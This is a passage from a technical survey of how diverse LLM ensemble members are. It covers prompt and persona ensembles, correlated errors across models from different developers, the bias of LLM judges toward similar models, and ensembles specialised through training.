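The vote gets worse even though the correlation falls by two thirds. B corrects the vote on many hard questions, but there are four times as many easy ones, and on those B is a worse third vote than another sample from A. B would need to be about 68% accurate for the replacement to break even. A prompt can therefore be ten points less accurate than the one it replaces and still be worth including if its errors are completely unrelated, but few prompts for the same model will meet that condition.

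### Choosing prompts for accuracy and difference

Hu, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Dipper*, tried to select prompts with this trade-off in mind. They gave GPT-4o seven reasoning instructions, such as "Let's think step-by-step to find the answer", and had it write 200 more. They then measured each prompt's accuracy on 20 questions and converted its wording into an embedding. A set of prompts gets the score

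log det(RRᵀ) + α Σ uᵢ

where R has one row for each prompt's embedding, uᵢ is the accuracy of prompt i, and α sets how much accuracy counts. The determinant is larger when the embeddings point in more varied directions. For two prompts with a cosine similarity of s, it equals 1 − s². Lowering the similarity from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore raises the first term from −1.66 to −0.29. At α = 1, a prompt that is ten percentage points more accurate adds only 0.1 to the second term, so differences in wording can easily dominate.

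There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five prompts from 200, too many to try, so the method starts with the most accurate prompt and keeps adding whichever one raises the score most. Hu, Lau and colleagues compared it with repeated sampling from one prompt, with random draws that favoured accurate prompts, and with taking the most accurate prompts. The full method did best on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. An ensemble of nine members based on Qwen2-MATH-1.5B scored nearly ten points above a single member, and an ensemble of three slightly beat the 7-billion-parameter version.

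Much of the ten points comes from voting at all, which repeated sampling also provides. An earlier test in the same paper isolates the prompts better. It used the seven original instructions, with no selection, and always seven members:

| Seven-member ensemble | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No added instruction, repeated sampling | 55.76% |
| One instruction for all members, averaged over the seven instructions | 56.55% |
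| A different instruction for each member | 57.31% |

About half of the 1.55-point gain came from having a reasoning instruction, and the other half came from mixing instructions. The test set had 480 questions, so the half from mixing amounts to between three and four questions. The comparison is also with the average instruction rather than the best one. The seven members gave about three distinct answers however many instructions they used, which suggests that the instructions changed how often the model reached each answer more than they produced new answers.

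The selection step measured each prompt's accuracy on only 20 questions, which gives a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The candidates' accuracies on a larger test mostly fell between 46% and 56%, so 20 questions can hardly rank them. Choosing the most accurate prompts was therefore a weak baseline, and it might do better with a few hundred development questions. The score predicted ensemble accuracy well on MATH, with a rank correlation as high as 0.8 at the best values of α, but much less well on GSM8K.

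### Personas on questions with right answers

An expert role names an expert but, unlike an instruction about method, does not describe what to do. Whether such roles help has been disputed since at least 2023. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. Across four families of open models, no role did significantly better than a prompt without one, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than those that did not.

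Zheng and colleagues also found that using the best role for each question would have raised accuracy significantly, which looks more promising for ensembles. But this is an oracle accuracy with 162 roles, so lucky guesses inflate it. Their methods for predicting the best role automatically often did no better than picking one at random. They found little pattern in which role worked best for which question, so a router would have little to learn.

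Roles change answers more than rewording does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". For every model and dataset, results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. This shows that the content of a persona matters, but the datasets included questions about beliefs and values, where variation doesn't indicate better or worse answers.

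*Principled Personas* reports more favorable results for expert roles than Zheng and colleagues did. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues ran nine open models on 27 tasks at a temperature of zero, so that any change in the answers came from the prompt. Depending on the model and the type of expert, roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when its role named a fairly specific field, such as ancient history. With even narrower roles, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on half as many.

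Irrelevant details did more damage. When the same study told models their name or favourite colour, accuracy fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. This figure uses the worst name or colour on each task, so it overstates the typical harm, but chance alone would not produce so large a fall. Names given to ensemble members just to tell them apart, such as Alice and Bob, may therefore lower accuracy and are worth testing.

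Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, offer an explanation for the mixed results. Personas improved behavior learned in later training, such as format, tone and refusal of harmful requests, but damaged recall of facts from pretraining. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal one and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks that another model scored out of ten, long personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. The science persona led the model to set out its answers in the structured form that the judging model preferred, but added no facts.

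So part of the benefit is style, but the MMLU losses show that personas also change which answer a model gives. In one example, Mistral-7B without a persona correctly found the probability that two dice total at least 3. With a mathematician persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. The conjectured reason is that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall.

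Personas had a different effect on two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Every persona raised their scores on reasoning, coding and science, and an expert from the matching field helped no more than a random one. Hu, Rostami and Thomason attribute the gain to the extra text in the prompt, which a control with neutral text of the same length would test. If this explanation is right, giving a panel of these models the personas of a chemist, a lawyer and a poet would mainly lengthen their prompts in slightly different ways.

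Assigning a model an expert role can also make its explanations worse. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions. Prompts without a role did better on conceptual and explanatory questions in finance, law, science and technology, where plain, concise language was an advantage.

None of these persona studies measured a vote across personas, so they are better evidence of how much accuracy each member loses than of how the ensemble performs. A role that lowers a member's accuracy by two points could still help the ensemble through rescue questions, but it would first have to make up for those two points, and the studies give little reason to expect its mistakes to fall on questions the other members get right.

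### When roles fade

An assigned role may have little effect even on the first answer. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested whether models were more accurate in roles that imply more knowledge, such as a graduate rather than someone who only finished primary school. The effects of education, specialisation and closeness to the subject were often inconsistent or negligible. Ensemble members that are supposed to differ in expertise may therefore differ only in the role their prompts assign.

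Role drift is the gradual loss of an assigned role over a long exchange. It matters little when ensemble members answer once and never see each other's work. In a long discussion, though, the role instruction may be one sentence among thousands of tokens, many of them written by other members, and a critic can end up writing the same things as everyone else. The ensemble is then nearly homogeneous again. One way to check for drift is to remove the names from late messages and see whether a reader can still tell which role wrote each one.

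### Information, tools and checks

Roles make much more sense when each comes with different tools or information. Suppose three ensemble members review a software change. The "tester" can run the program, the "security engineer" can search a database of known vulnerabilities, and the "product manager" has the customer's specification. Each can catch mistakes that the other two could not find from the code alone, however many times they were sampled. The different tools and information produce this useful disagreement, and the role labels may contribute nothing to it.

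Running the ensemble twice with the same documents, tools and instructions, once with the role names and once with "member 1", "member 2" and "member 3", shows the effect of the labels. A third run, in which one member gets all the documents and tools and the same total computation, tests whether the benefit comes from the material rather than from dividing it up. Comparisons in published work are often less careful. The review in *Principled Personas* mentions one study in which a stronger model processed the personas' responses, which could have improved the results by itself.

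Having members check their own answers can help even without personas. When Hu, Lau and colleagues had five members reflect on and revise their first answers before the vote, accuracy on MATH rose from 57% to 65%, about five times the gain from giving seven members different instructions. The extra step also used more computation, and they did not report what accuracy they would have reached by using that computation for more samples.

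An ensemble whose members have different information needs a suitable aggregator. Suppose each of three members has one of three documents, and every four-option question depends on exactly one of them. The member with the right document is correct 90% of the time, and the other two guess at random. A vote with ties broken at random gets only about 52% of the questions right, because the two guesses can outvote or tie with the informed answer. If the members without the right document abstain, or the aggregator can identify the member that has it, accuracy is 90%. A single member with all three documents might do as well, if it can handle that much text.

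## Different models: architecture, developer and lineage

Prompts can only draw on what one model has learned, while a second model may have learned something else. Mixing models often reduces the number of mistakes an ensemble's members share, but models from separate companies still share far more than chance would produce. Most experiments also can't show which difference between two models matters.

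### What changes along with the model

| Difference | What it covers | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Design of the network, such as dense or mixture-of-experts | Two designs, same data and training |
| Size | Number of parameters | Two sizes, same design, data and training |
| Pretraining data | Text the model first learned from | One design, two collections of text |
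| Post-training | Instruction tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | One pretrained model, finished in two ways |
| Developer | A company's data sources, tools and habits | None, because it bundles the other four |

Models from different companies share a lineage if the companies fine-tuned the same released weights or trained on answers from the same teacher model. Even within one company, two models may have little in common beyond the name.

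Two networks with the same design, data and training still make somewhat different errors if their weights start from different random numbers. Only the difference beyond this baseline is an effect of architecture or data. The models also need similar accuracy, since accuracy alone changes most measures of how much their errors overlap. Training large models in matched sets like this is expensive, so researchers mostly study models that companies have already released and use regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to the overlap.

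### Shared wrong answers across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues ran regressions of this kind on three datasets. Two came from the leaderboards described earlier, with 349 models answering 12,032 questions on Hugging Face and 71 models answering 14,042 on Helm. For the third, 20 models from five companies rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and the researchers rated 450 of these by hand.

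When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option more often than chance in every pair on Hugging Face and in 97.5% of pairs on Helm. The high average rates of shared wrong answers reported earlier, 42% on Hugging Face and 60% on Helm, were therefore not due to a few closely related models.

The next table gives the main regression results. The baseline is a pair of models with average accuracy that come from different developers and, on Hugging Face, also have different base architectures. The résumé figures are correlations between two models' deviations from the human ratings.

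| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline pair | 39.8% | 60.2% | 0.65 |
| Same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | not available | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

On Helm, the rise associated with high accuracy is six times as large as the rise associated with a shared developer. On Hugging Face, sharing both a developer and an architecture adds 14 points, nearly three times as much as high accuracy does. The mix of models may explain the difference. Many entries on an open leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same few released models, so two models with the same architecture label often share their original weights too. The 7.6 points therefore can't be attributed to network design alone.

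These features explain between a third and three fifths of the variation among pairs. Shared lineage may explain some of the rest. A Llama 3.2 model that also processes images agreed with a text-only Llama 3.1 model on 97% of their joint errors, which would be expected if Meta built the first on the second's family. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,000 Helm questions, or 22% of the total, and chose different options on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two, and an ensemble builder who relied on company names would have counted them as separate members despite this overlap.

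A hiring simulation in the same study shows how such overlap can leave applicants without interviews. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. With language models the share was about 20%, although some of those applicants may have suited no job.

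In the same simulation, firms that used each developer's latest model hired the best applicants more reliably than firms that chose models at random, even though the latest models were more alike. Anyone assembling an ensemble faces the same trade-off between diversity and accuracy, although the simulation modeled a hiring market.

### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Goel and colleagues used CAPA, the chance-adjusted metric described earlier, and reported that the mistakes of popular frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues independently found the same pattern with a different metric, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of how similarity was measured.

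The dispute is about what causes the overlap. The difficulty adjustments by Jo, Garg and Raghavan and by Zinner, described earlier, suggest that much of it comes from the questions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that developers are building the same model.

A selection effect can also make more accurate models look more alike. They get fewer questions wrong, and the ones they still miss are unusual. These may have an especially tempting wrong option, ambiguous wording or a mistake in the answer key. As an invented example, suppose the key is wrong on 20 questions out of 1,000, and every model gives the correct answer to those 20 and is marked wrong. Two weaker models are both wrong on another 300 questions and choose the same option on 40% of them, so their measured agreement is (120 + 20)/320, or 44%. Two stronger models are both wrong on only 60 others, again with 40% agreement, so their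 measured agreement is (24 + 20)/80, or 55%. The stronger pair's figure is higher even though both pairs agree equally often on their real mistakes.

The best way to improve an ensemble depends on why its models fail together. Replacing one strong model with another of the same strength will seldom help if the questions they miss are hard, but a model with different training might help if they all learned the same falsehood.

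Similarity also matters when a model picks among the members' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered 51%. The correlation between the score a judge gave a model and the model's similarity to that judge averaged 0.84 across judges. After a correction for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge.

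A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would also have given, and to reject a right answer to a question it gets wrong. Kim and colleagues saw this effect on Helm, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. A selector that shares a lineage with one member is therefore likely to favour that member's mistakes.

Differences between models also helped in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones in 12 pairs, and the strong model gained more on tasks where the two models were less alike.

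### Testing architecture on its own

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to look back at any earlier token. A dense transformer uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its blocks. A state-space model compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory that it updates with each token. A diffusion language model starts with a stretch of masked or random tokens and fills in or revises many of them at once, over several passes.

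These designs could plausibly lead to different errors on some tasks. A model with a fixed-size memory may lose a detail from page 3 of a contract that a model with attention could retrieve, and a diffusion model can revise the start of a sentence after producing the end. There is less reason to expect design to matter much for factual recall, because a network of any design can learn a wrong date from its training text.

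Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, had 14 models write programs, including the state-space model falcon-mamba-7b. Nearly all of that model's programs failed every test, and the analysis excluded such programs, so the study can't show whether state-space models fail on different inputs from other models.

Ali's published correlations for ten models allow a rougher comparison, though the interpretation here is this reference's, not a finding Ali reports. Gemma-4-31B, a dense model, has a φadj of 0.78 with its mixture-of-experts sibling Gemma-4-26B-A4B and 0.75 with DiffusionGemma-26B, but only 0.66 with Qwen3.6-27B. At first sight, lineage matters more than architecture.

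Accuracy confounds that comparison. A weak model often has a high φadj with a strong one, because most of the questions it gets right are easy ones that the strong model also gets right. Gemma-4-31B reaches 0.74 with both GLM-4.7-Flash and Nemotron-3-Nano, which come from other developers and are nearly as accurate as DiffusionGemma. The 0.75 is therefore weak evidence of a family resemblance.

A fairer method measures a model's correlations with both Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B. These two have almost equal accuracy on SuperGPQA, so the correlations should be similar unless the model is related to one of them.

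| Third model | Accuracy | φadj with Gemma-4-31B | φadj with Qwen3.6-27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 64.8% | 0.78 | 0.66 | +0.12 |
| DiffusionGemma-26B | 54.9% | 0.75 | 0.68 | +0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.5% | 0.71 | 0.69 | +0.02 |
| Magistral-Small | 47.4% | 0.59 | 0.58 | +0.01 |
| MedGemma-27B | 46.7% | 0.68 | 0.67 | +0.01 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 50.7% | 0.74 | 0.75 | −0.01 |
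| GLM-4.7-Flash | 53.2% | 0.74 | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 59.4% | 0.68 | 0.73 | −0.05 |

The two models that resemble Gemma more than Qwen by the widest margins are themselves Gemmas, although one is a mixture of experts and the other, judging by its name, is a diffusion model. The model with the widest margin towards Qwen is an older Qwen. MedGemma is an exception, because Google made it by training an earlier generation of Gemma on medical material, yet it resembles Gemma and Qwen equally. The change of generation and the extra training may have made it less similar to Gemma, or the pattern may be weaker than the top rows suggest. DiffusionGemma's margin is only about 40 questions out of 3,000.

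Nemotron-3-Nano combines state-space layers with attention, while GLM-4.7-Flash is a transformer of similar accuracy. In the table, their correlations with each of the other eight models differ by at most 0.03. The state-space layers don't seem to have made Nemotron's errors noticeably more unusual on these science questions.

The practical difference is larger for someone who already runs Gemma-4-31B. Its mixture-of-experts sibling correctly answers about 4.4% of all questions that Gemma-4-31B misses, measured as a share of the full set, and Qwen3.6 does so for about 7.2%. Qwen3.6's higher accuracy explains very little of this gap. If it had the sibling's φadj of 0.78, its figure would be only about 4.6%.

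### Forecasters from different developers

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with only their background text, and asked for the probability of a "yes" on each. The correlations between the models' errors (forecast minus outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0) ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. All three models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, but leaving out 154 questions where this was suspected barely changed the mean correlation.

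Spiro concluded that the three models function as a single oracle with noise. With a correlation of 0.77, the standard formula gives an effective number of models of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2. Spiro gives 1.3, which is 1/0.77, the limit for infinitely many models.

Much of this correlation would exist even if the models were nothing alike. If an event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above zero is too high. Two forecasters who know nothing might give independent random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, on events that happen half the time. The outcome would contribute 0.25 to the covariance of their errors, and each error would have a variance of 0.26, so the correlation would be 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. A correlation of 0.77 does mean that averaging removes little of the total error, but it is poor evidence that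 the models learned the same biases, because some of the shared error comes from events that nobody could predict well.

Averaging the three models' forecasts would still have reduced the error, even though the models were highly correlated. Spiro's reported errors, biases and correlations imply that the plain average would have had a mean squared error of about 0.150, roughly 7% lower than the 0.161 of Claude, the best of the three. The individual models averaged 0.175. The Metaculus community did much better than Claude or the ensemble, at 0.084.

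Aitchison and colleagues came closer to measuring what each model adds by giving five models the same research material for each of 113 questions and comparing their forecasts. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts similar to Gemini 3 Pro's, although the three models come from different companies. The forecasts of Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting differed more from Gemini's. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two, while adding the fine-tuned model gained about 2.7 points.

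That difference fits the earlier result that Grok 4 was the hardest model to replace. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that distinctive pretraining might explain it, but their experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of post-training, or from a tendency to give more or less extreme probabilities. Leaving Grok 4 out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, which is a small margin on 113 questions. Under this logarithmic score, doubling the probability given to the actual outcome on two questions raises the average by 1.8 points.

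The two forecasting studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because models from different companies can share most of their error and one that differs from the rest can still be worth adding. The developer's name is a poor guide to which model will differ, as Kimi's closeness to Gemini shows.

### Programs from different models

In programming, tests can often identify a correct answer, so a solution that only one model finds is much more useful than it would be in a vote. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) compared ten models of about 7 to 16 billion parameters, a smaller and a larger one from each of five families. The models were asked to repair 164 bugs in short Java functions and 525 from real open-source projects, and to solve 454 contest problems.

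At best, the pooled candidates solved 83% more problems than the best single model. Small models contributed solutions the larger ones missed. Part of the increase must come from pooling many more candidates, since repeated sampling from one model also finds rare solutions. The figure is therefore an upper limit on an ensemble's gain and doesn't isolate the effect of mixing models.

Selecting the most typical candidates worked badly because the models often converged on the same plausible but wrong program, which Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the popularity trap. Their selection rules compared the text and structure of programs, which may make the trap worse, because correct programs can look different from one another. A strategy that favoured varied candidates reached up to 95% of the ceiling, and it also worked with only two models. But it picks a shortlist rather than a single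 answer, so someone still has to test the programs, and passing the available tests doesn't prove that a program is correct.

Almeida and colleagues compared model-written programs with human ones for three contest problems, using human submissions from before language models were common. They paired programs and counted a pair as failing a test only when both programs failed it. This again gives an upper bound on the benefit of pairing, since a real system would need to know which program to trust. They then divided the average failure rate of single programs by the failure rate of pairs. If single programs fail once in 10,000 tests and their failures are independent, pairs fail once in 100 million and the ratio is 10,000.

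| Problem and single-program failure rate | Two human programs | Two model programs | One of each | Independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1, 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 6,342 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors, 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 407 | 100,000 |

When single-program failure rates were equal, mixed pairs did best on both problems, so individual accuracy doesn't explain their advantage. On Factovisors they still failed together about 250 times as often as independent programs would. The ratios are unstable at low failure rates, where one remaining fault can dominate. On 3n+1, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, pairing human programs with those from open-weight models gave a ratio of over 2.9 million, 29 times what independent programs would give. Almeida and colleagues warn that this number is deceptive because the human program supplied almost all of the reliability.

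The pool of model programs mixes all the models, so the comparison tests human authors against models, not one developer against another. Within that pool, programming language mattered a great deal. At a failure rate of 1 in 20,000 on 3n+1, pairing a C++ program with a Java one gave a ratio of 44,378, compared with about 4,790 for pairs drawn at random from the whole pool. Asking for another language, which anyone can do with a single model, may have changed how the models solved the problem or simply avoided faults specific to one language.

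### Why separately built models converge

Shared data is the most obvious cause. Developers collect much of the same web text and public code, so their models can learn the same errors and have the same gaps. The programming study includes an example of such a gap. On the 3n+1 problem, 71% of the Pascal programs from open-weight models and 50% of those from commercial models failed completely, compared with 21% and 0.1% in C++. Among human programmers, 27% of Pascal submissions failed completely, compared with 35% across all four languages, so Pascal is not simply harder. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models had too few Pascal examples to learn from.

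Spiro offers suggestive evidence of shared errors, as opposed to gaps. On questions about technology, the models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 points on average, and so did human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. Human and model biases had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics, but with so few topics, this just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Models could have picked up these biases from the articles that shaped human opinion.

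Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, can spread mistakes more directly because the student learns some of the teacher's wrong answers. Two students of one teacher can then share errors even if their architectures and developers differ. Distillation seems unlikely to explain the near-identical wrong answers from text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, since students rarely copy a teacher that exactly. Shared weights or a mix-up in the records would fit better. The strongest sign of common ancestry is agreement on wrong answers when no wrong option is especially tempting, because unrelated models would then match only by chance.

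Similar post-training could also make models more alike. Developers tend to reward the same kinds of helpful answer, and Spiro suggests that this may lead models to state probabilities in similar ways. All three models in that study overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average. Comparing two models' errors before and after post-training would test the idea. Less variety in each model's answers isn't enough to show convergence, because each model could favour a different answer.

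The remaining cause is shared difficulty, which made even the independently written programs fail together. A question's difficulty depends partly on who is answering. On the 3n+1 problem, human programs failed about 43% of the time on a group of 3,725 test cases, and the same cases were hard for open-weight models. Commercial models failed on them only about 2.5% of the time. Adding another open-weight model to an ensemble of open-weight models would have helped little on those cases, however different its architecture, while a commercial model would have solved most of them. The commercial model's value to the ensemble would have come largely from being more accurate on its own, rather than from disagreeing with the other models.

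## Training specialisation: members made different by their weights

Anyone who can train models can make ensemble members differ on purpose, instead of hoping that two companies' models do. They can leave the difference to chance, train members on different data, or reward difference directly.

| Method | What differs in training | Weights that change | Usual way of combining |
|---|---|---|---|
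| Random seeds | Starting weights, order of examples | All, in every member | Average of probabilities |
| Separate adapters | Adapter's starting weights, order of examples, sometimes data | Small added matrices on a fixed base | Average of probabilities |
| Domain experts | Subject matter | All, in each copy of one base | Router or weighted average |
| Role training | Each member's part in a discussion | All, in each copy of one base | Debate, then a vote |
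| Diversity objective | An extra term in the loss | All members, trained together | Average of outputs |

### Seeds and adapters

The simplest method, called a deep ensemble, is to train the same network several times, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples each time, and average the predicted probabilities. It is hard to improve on. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) note in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that few of the many proposals for making the members more diverse achieve more than a modest gain. Training each member on a different random sample of the data works well for decision trees, but more often than not it makes deep ensembles worse.

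Few people can afford to pretrain a large language model five times, so ensemble members usually share one base model and differ only in their LoRA adapters. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The adapter leaves W fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows contain 65,536 together. B usually starts at zero, so every member starts out behaving exactly like the base model. If the members train on the same data, they differ only because of the random initial values in A and the order of the examples.

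Even this much variation seems to help. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (2023) reports that ensembles were more accurate than a single adapter on commonsense questions and better calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Strong weight decay, which keeps each member close to the base model by pulling the adapter's weights towards zero, typically improved the results further. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) compares a similar ensemble, with five adapters on Mistral-7b, with the average of five single adapters. This comparison measures the ensemble's gain over a typical member, but not lift.

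Members that share a base model can still produce very different outputs. *POETS* (2026) describes an ensemble of adapters on one shared model and warns that its diversity can collapse. To counter this, it gives the adapters a different learning rate (the size of each training step) from the shared weights. In the best configuration with Qwen3-8B, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members came close to its maximum of 1 after only 5% of the training. This early diversity helped the ensemble explore, and the divergence then fell slowly as the members converged.

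### Specialists and the equal vote

Fine-tuning copies of a model on different subjects makes them good at different questions. A vote works best when several members can answer the same question, so specialists need an aggregator that picks the one member best suited to each question.

Suppose half of a set of yes-or-no questions are about law and half about medicine. A law specialist gets 90% of the law questions right and guesses on the medical ones, while a medical specialist does the reverse. Each is 70% accurate overall, and their errors are independent within each subject. The table compares an equal vote, with ties broken at random, with a router that always sends a question to the right specialist.

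| Ensemble | Each member | Equal vote | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| One law and one medical specialist | 70% | **70%** | **90%** |
| The same two, plus a generalist that is 70% accurate on both subjects | 70% | **80%** | **90%** |
| Three such generalists | 70% | **78.4%** | **70%** |

Voting doesn't help the two specialists, because every disagreement is a tie. Adding a generalist breaks those ties and raises the vote's score to 80%, but that is only half of the possible gain. The members that each had a different document had the same problem, and it gets worse with more specialists. With five subjects and one specialist in each, an equal vote scores only 65%. For three generalists, voting works better than routing, because a vote can cancel some of their errors while a router has no basis for choosing among them.

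Averaging probabilities can avoid this waste. If the medical specialist gives each of two answers to a law question a probability of 0.5 and the law specialist gives its choice 0.9, the average for the law specialist's choice is 0.7, and the ensemble gets 90% right without a router. This only works if specialists are unsure outside their subject, and fine-tuning a model on law alone does not train it to be unsure about medicine.

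Branch-Train-Merge, which Margaret Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, handles the weighting automatically. They copied one partly trained language model, trained each copy on a different domain, such as legal or medical text, and combined the copies' next-token probabilities. The weight of expert j is proportional to

πⱼ × pⱼ(text so far)

where πⱼ is the expert's weight before any text has appeared and pⱼ is the probability it gives to the text so far. With two experts and equal starting weights, if the law expert gives each of the first ten tokens twice the probability that the medical expert does, its weight rises to 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. The ensemble is then almost a router.

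Li and colleagues also tried ensembles of experts trained on random portions of the data, and these did poorly. Since both versions had separately trained members, this is unusually direct evidence that an ensemble's gain depended on how its members differed. However, they measured how well the ensembles predicted text, not how often they answered questions correctly.

A specialised member can also be useful in an average when the whole task falls within its specialty, as the fine-tuned forecaster was in Aitchison and colleagues' best ensemble.

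### Generators and critics

Members can also specialise in different steps of answering the same question. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) made six copies of a base model, using three as "generators" to write first answers and three as "critics" to revise them. Unlike the prompted roles discussed earlier, these roles had separate weights.

The training used 500 problems without their answers. The generators answered each problem, the critics revised the answers after receiving a summary of the others' work, and the majority vote on the final versions was treated as correct. Each generator then trained on its own first answers that matched the vote. Each critic trained on its own discussions that ended in the voted answer. These were a chosen mixture of discussions that began with a wrong answer and discussions that began with a right one, which teaches the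 critic to correct mistakes and leave good answers alone. At test time the same procedure ran without the training step.

The main comparison is with a single model fine-tuned on the pooled answers that matched the vote, then copied to run the debate. The figures are accuracies on 500 problems from the three easier levels of MATH, after one round of training.

| Base model | One answer | Debate, no training | One fine-tuned model, debate | Separate generators, no critics | Separate generators and critics |
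|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 50.8% | **60.6%** |
| Phi-3 (4B) | 45.6% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 56.6% | **58.8%** |
| Mistral (7B) | 16.6% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 19.0% | **22.5%** |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 46.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 50.5% | **57.4%** |

The full method scored 2 to 5 points higher than the single fine-tuned model. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so no single comparison is conclusive, but the full method also scored higher on arithmetic and grade-school problems with all four base models.

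In the column without critics, three generators trained on different data never beat the single fine-tuned model on MATH, so different data alone did not produce the gain. The critics may have helped because they were different, or because they had practised correcting answers. A fairer test of diversity would train one generator and one critic on the pooled data and run each three times, but Subramaniam and colleagues did not report that comparison.

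Their evidence for diversity comes mainly from repeated training. Over five rounds, Phi-3 rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and Mistral from 22.5% to 28.2%, while the single fine-tuned model stopped improving after one round and then declined. Subramaniam and colleagues tracked diversity in several ways:

- how improbable one critic finds the other critics' responses, which rose over the rounds;
- how far apart the embeddings of the responses are, which held steady;
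- how many members dissent from the majority answer, which also held steady.

Diversity fell sharply with a single fine-tuned model. The embedding measure covers only responses that agree with the vote, so it measures differences in reasoning that leads to the same answer, and these differences cannot directly affect a final vote. Diversity and accuracy rose together over the rounds, but each round also gave the members more training, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

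Two simpler sources of variety did not match the gain from separate training. Raising the single model's sampling temperature to 2 gave lower accuracy. Copies of Llama-3 that were told in the prompt that they were "GEN1" or "CRIT1", with a short description of the job, scored 50.8%, slightly below the untrained debate. Training evidently improved the critics in a way that the role prompt alone did not.

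Subramaniam and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of how specialisation arises. Each member has a skill score for each of three topics, and training on the questions it gets right raises its stronger skills faster. The scores always add up to one because capacity is limited. A member with scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 moves to about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29 after one round, and small accidental leads eventually become full specialisation. If real training went that far, an equal vote would waste three members that each know only one topic, so the ensemble would need a router or critics that recognise the informed answer.

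MALT, which Sumeet Motwani and colleagues introduced in late 2024, divides the work into generating, verifying and refining. The method samples several answers, several critiques of each answer and several revisions for each critique, then checks the revisions against the known correct answer. Each answer or critique gets credit according to how many of the revisions that follow from it are correct. Because each member works on the previous one's output, any gain comes from members passing on useful work rather than from independent votes. Unlike multiagent fine-tuning, MALT needs correct answers for training.

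### Rewarding difference directly

Negative-correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed in the 1990s, builds the disagreement into the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For a numerical prediction, member i's loss is

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²

The first term penalises distance from the true value y, and the second rewards distance from the ensemble's average f̄. Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*, explain the effect of λ by rewriting the average loss over all members as

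(1 − λ) × members' mean squared error + λ × ensemble's squared error

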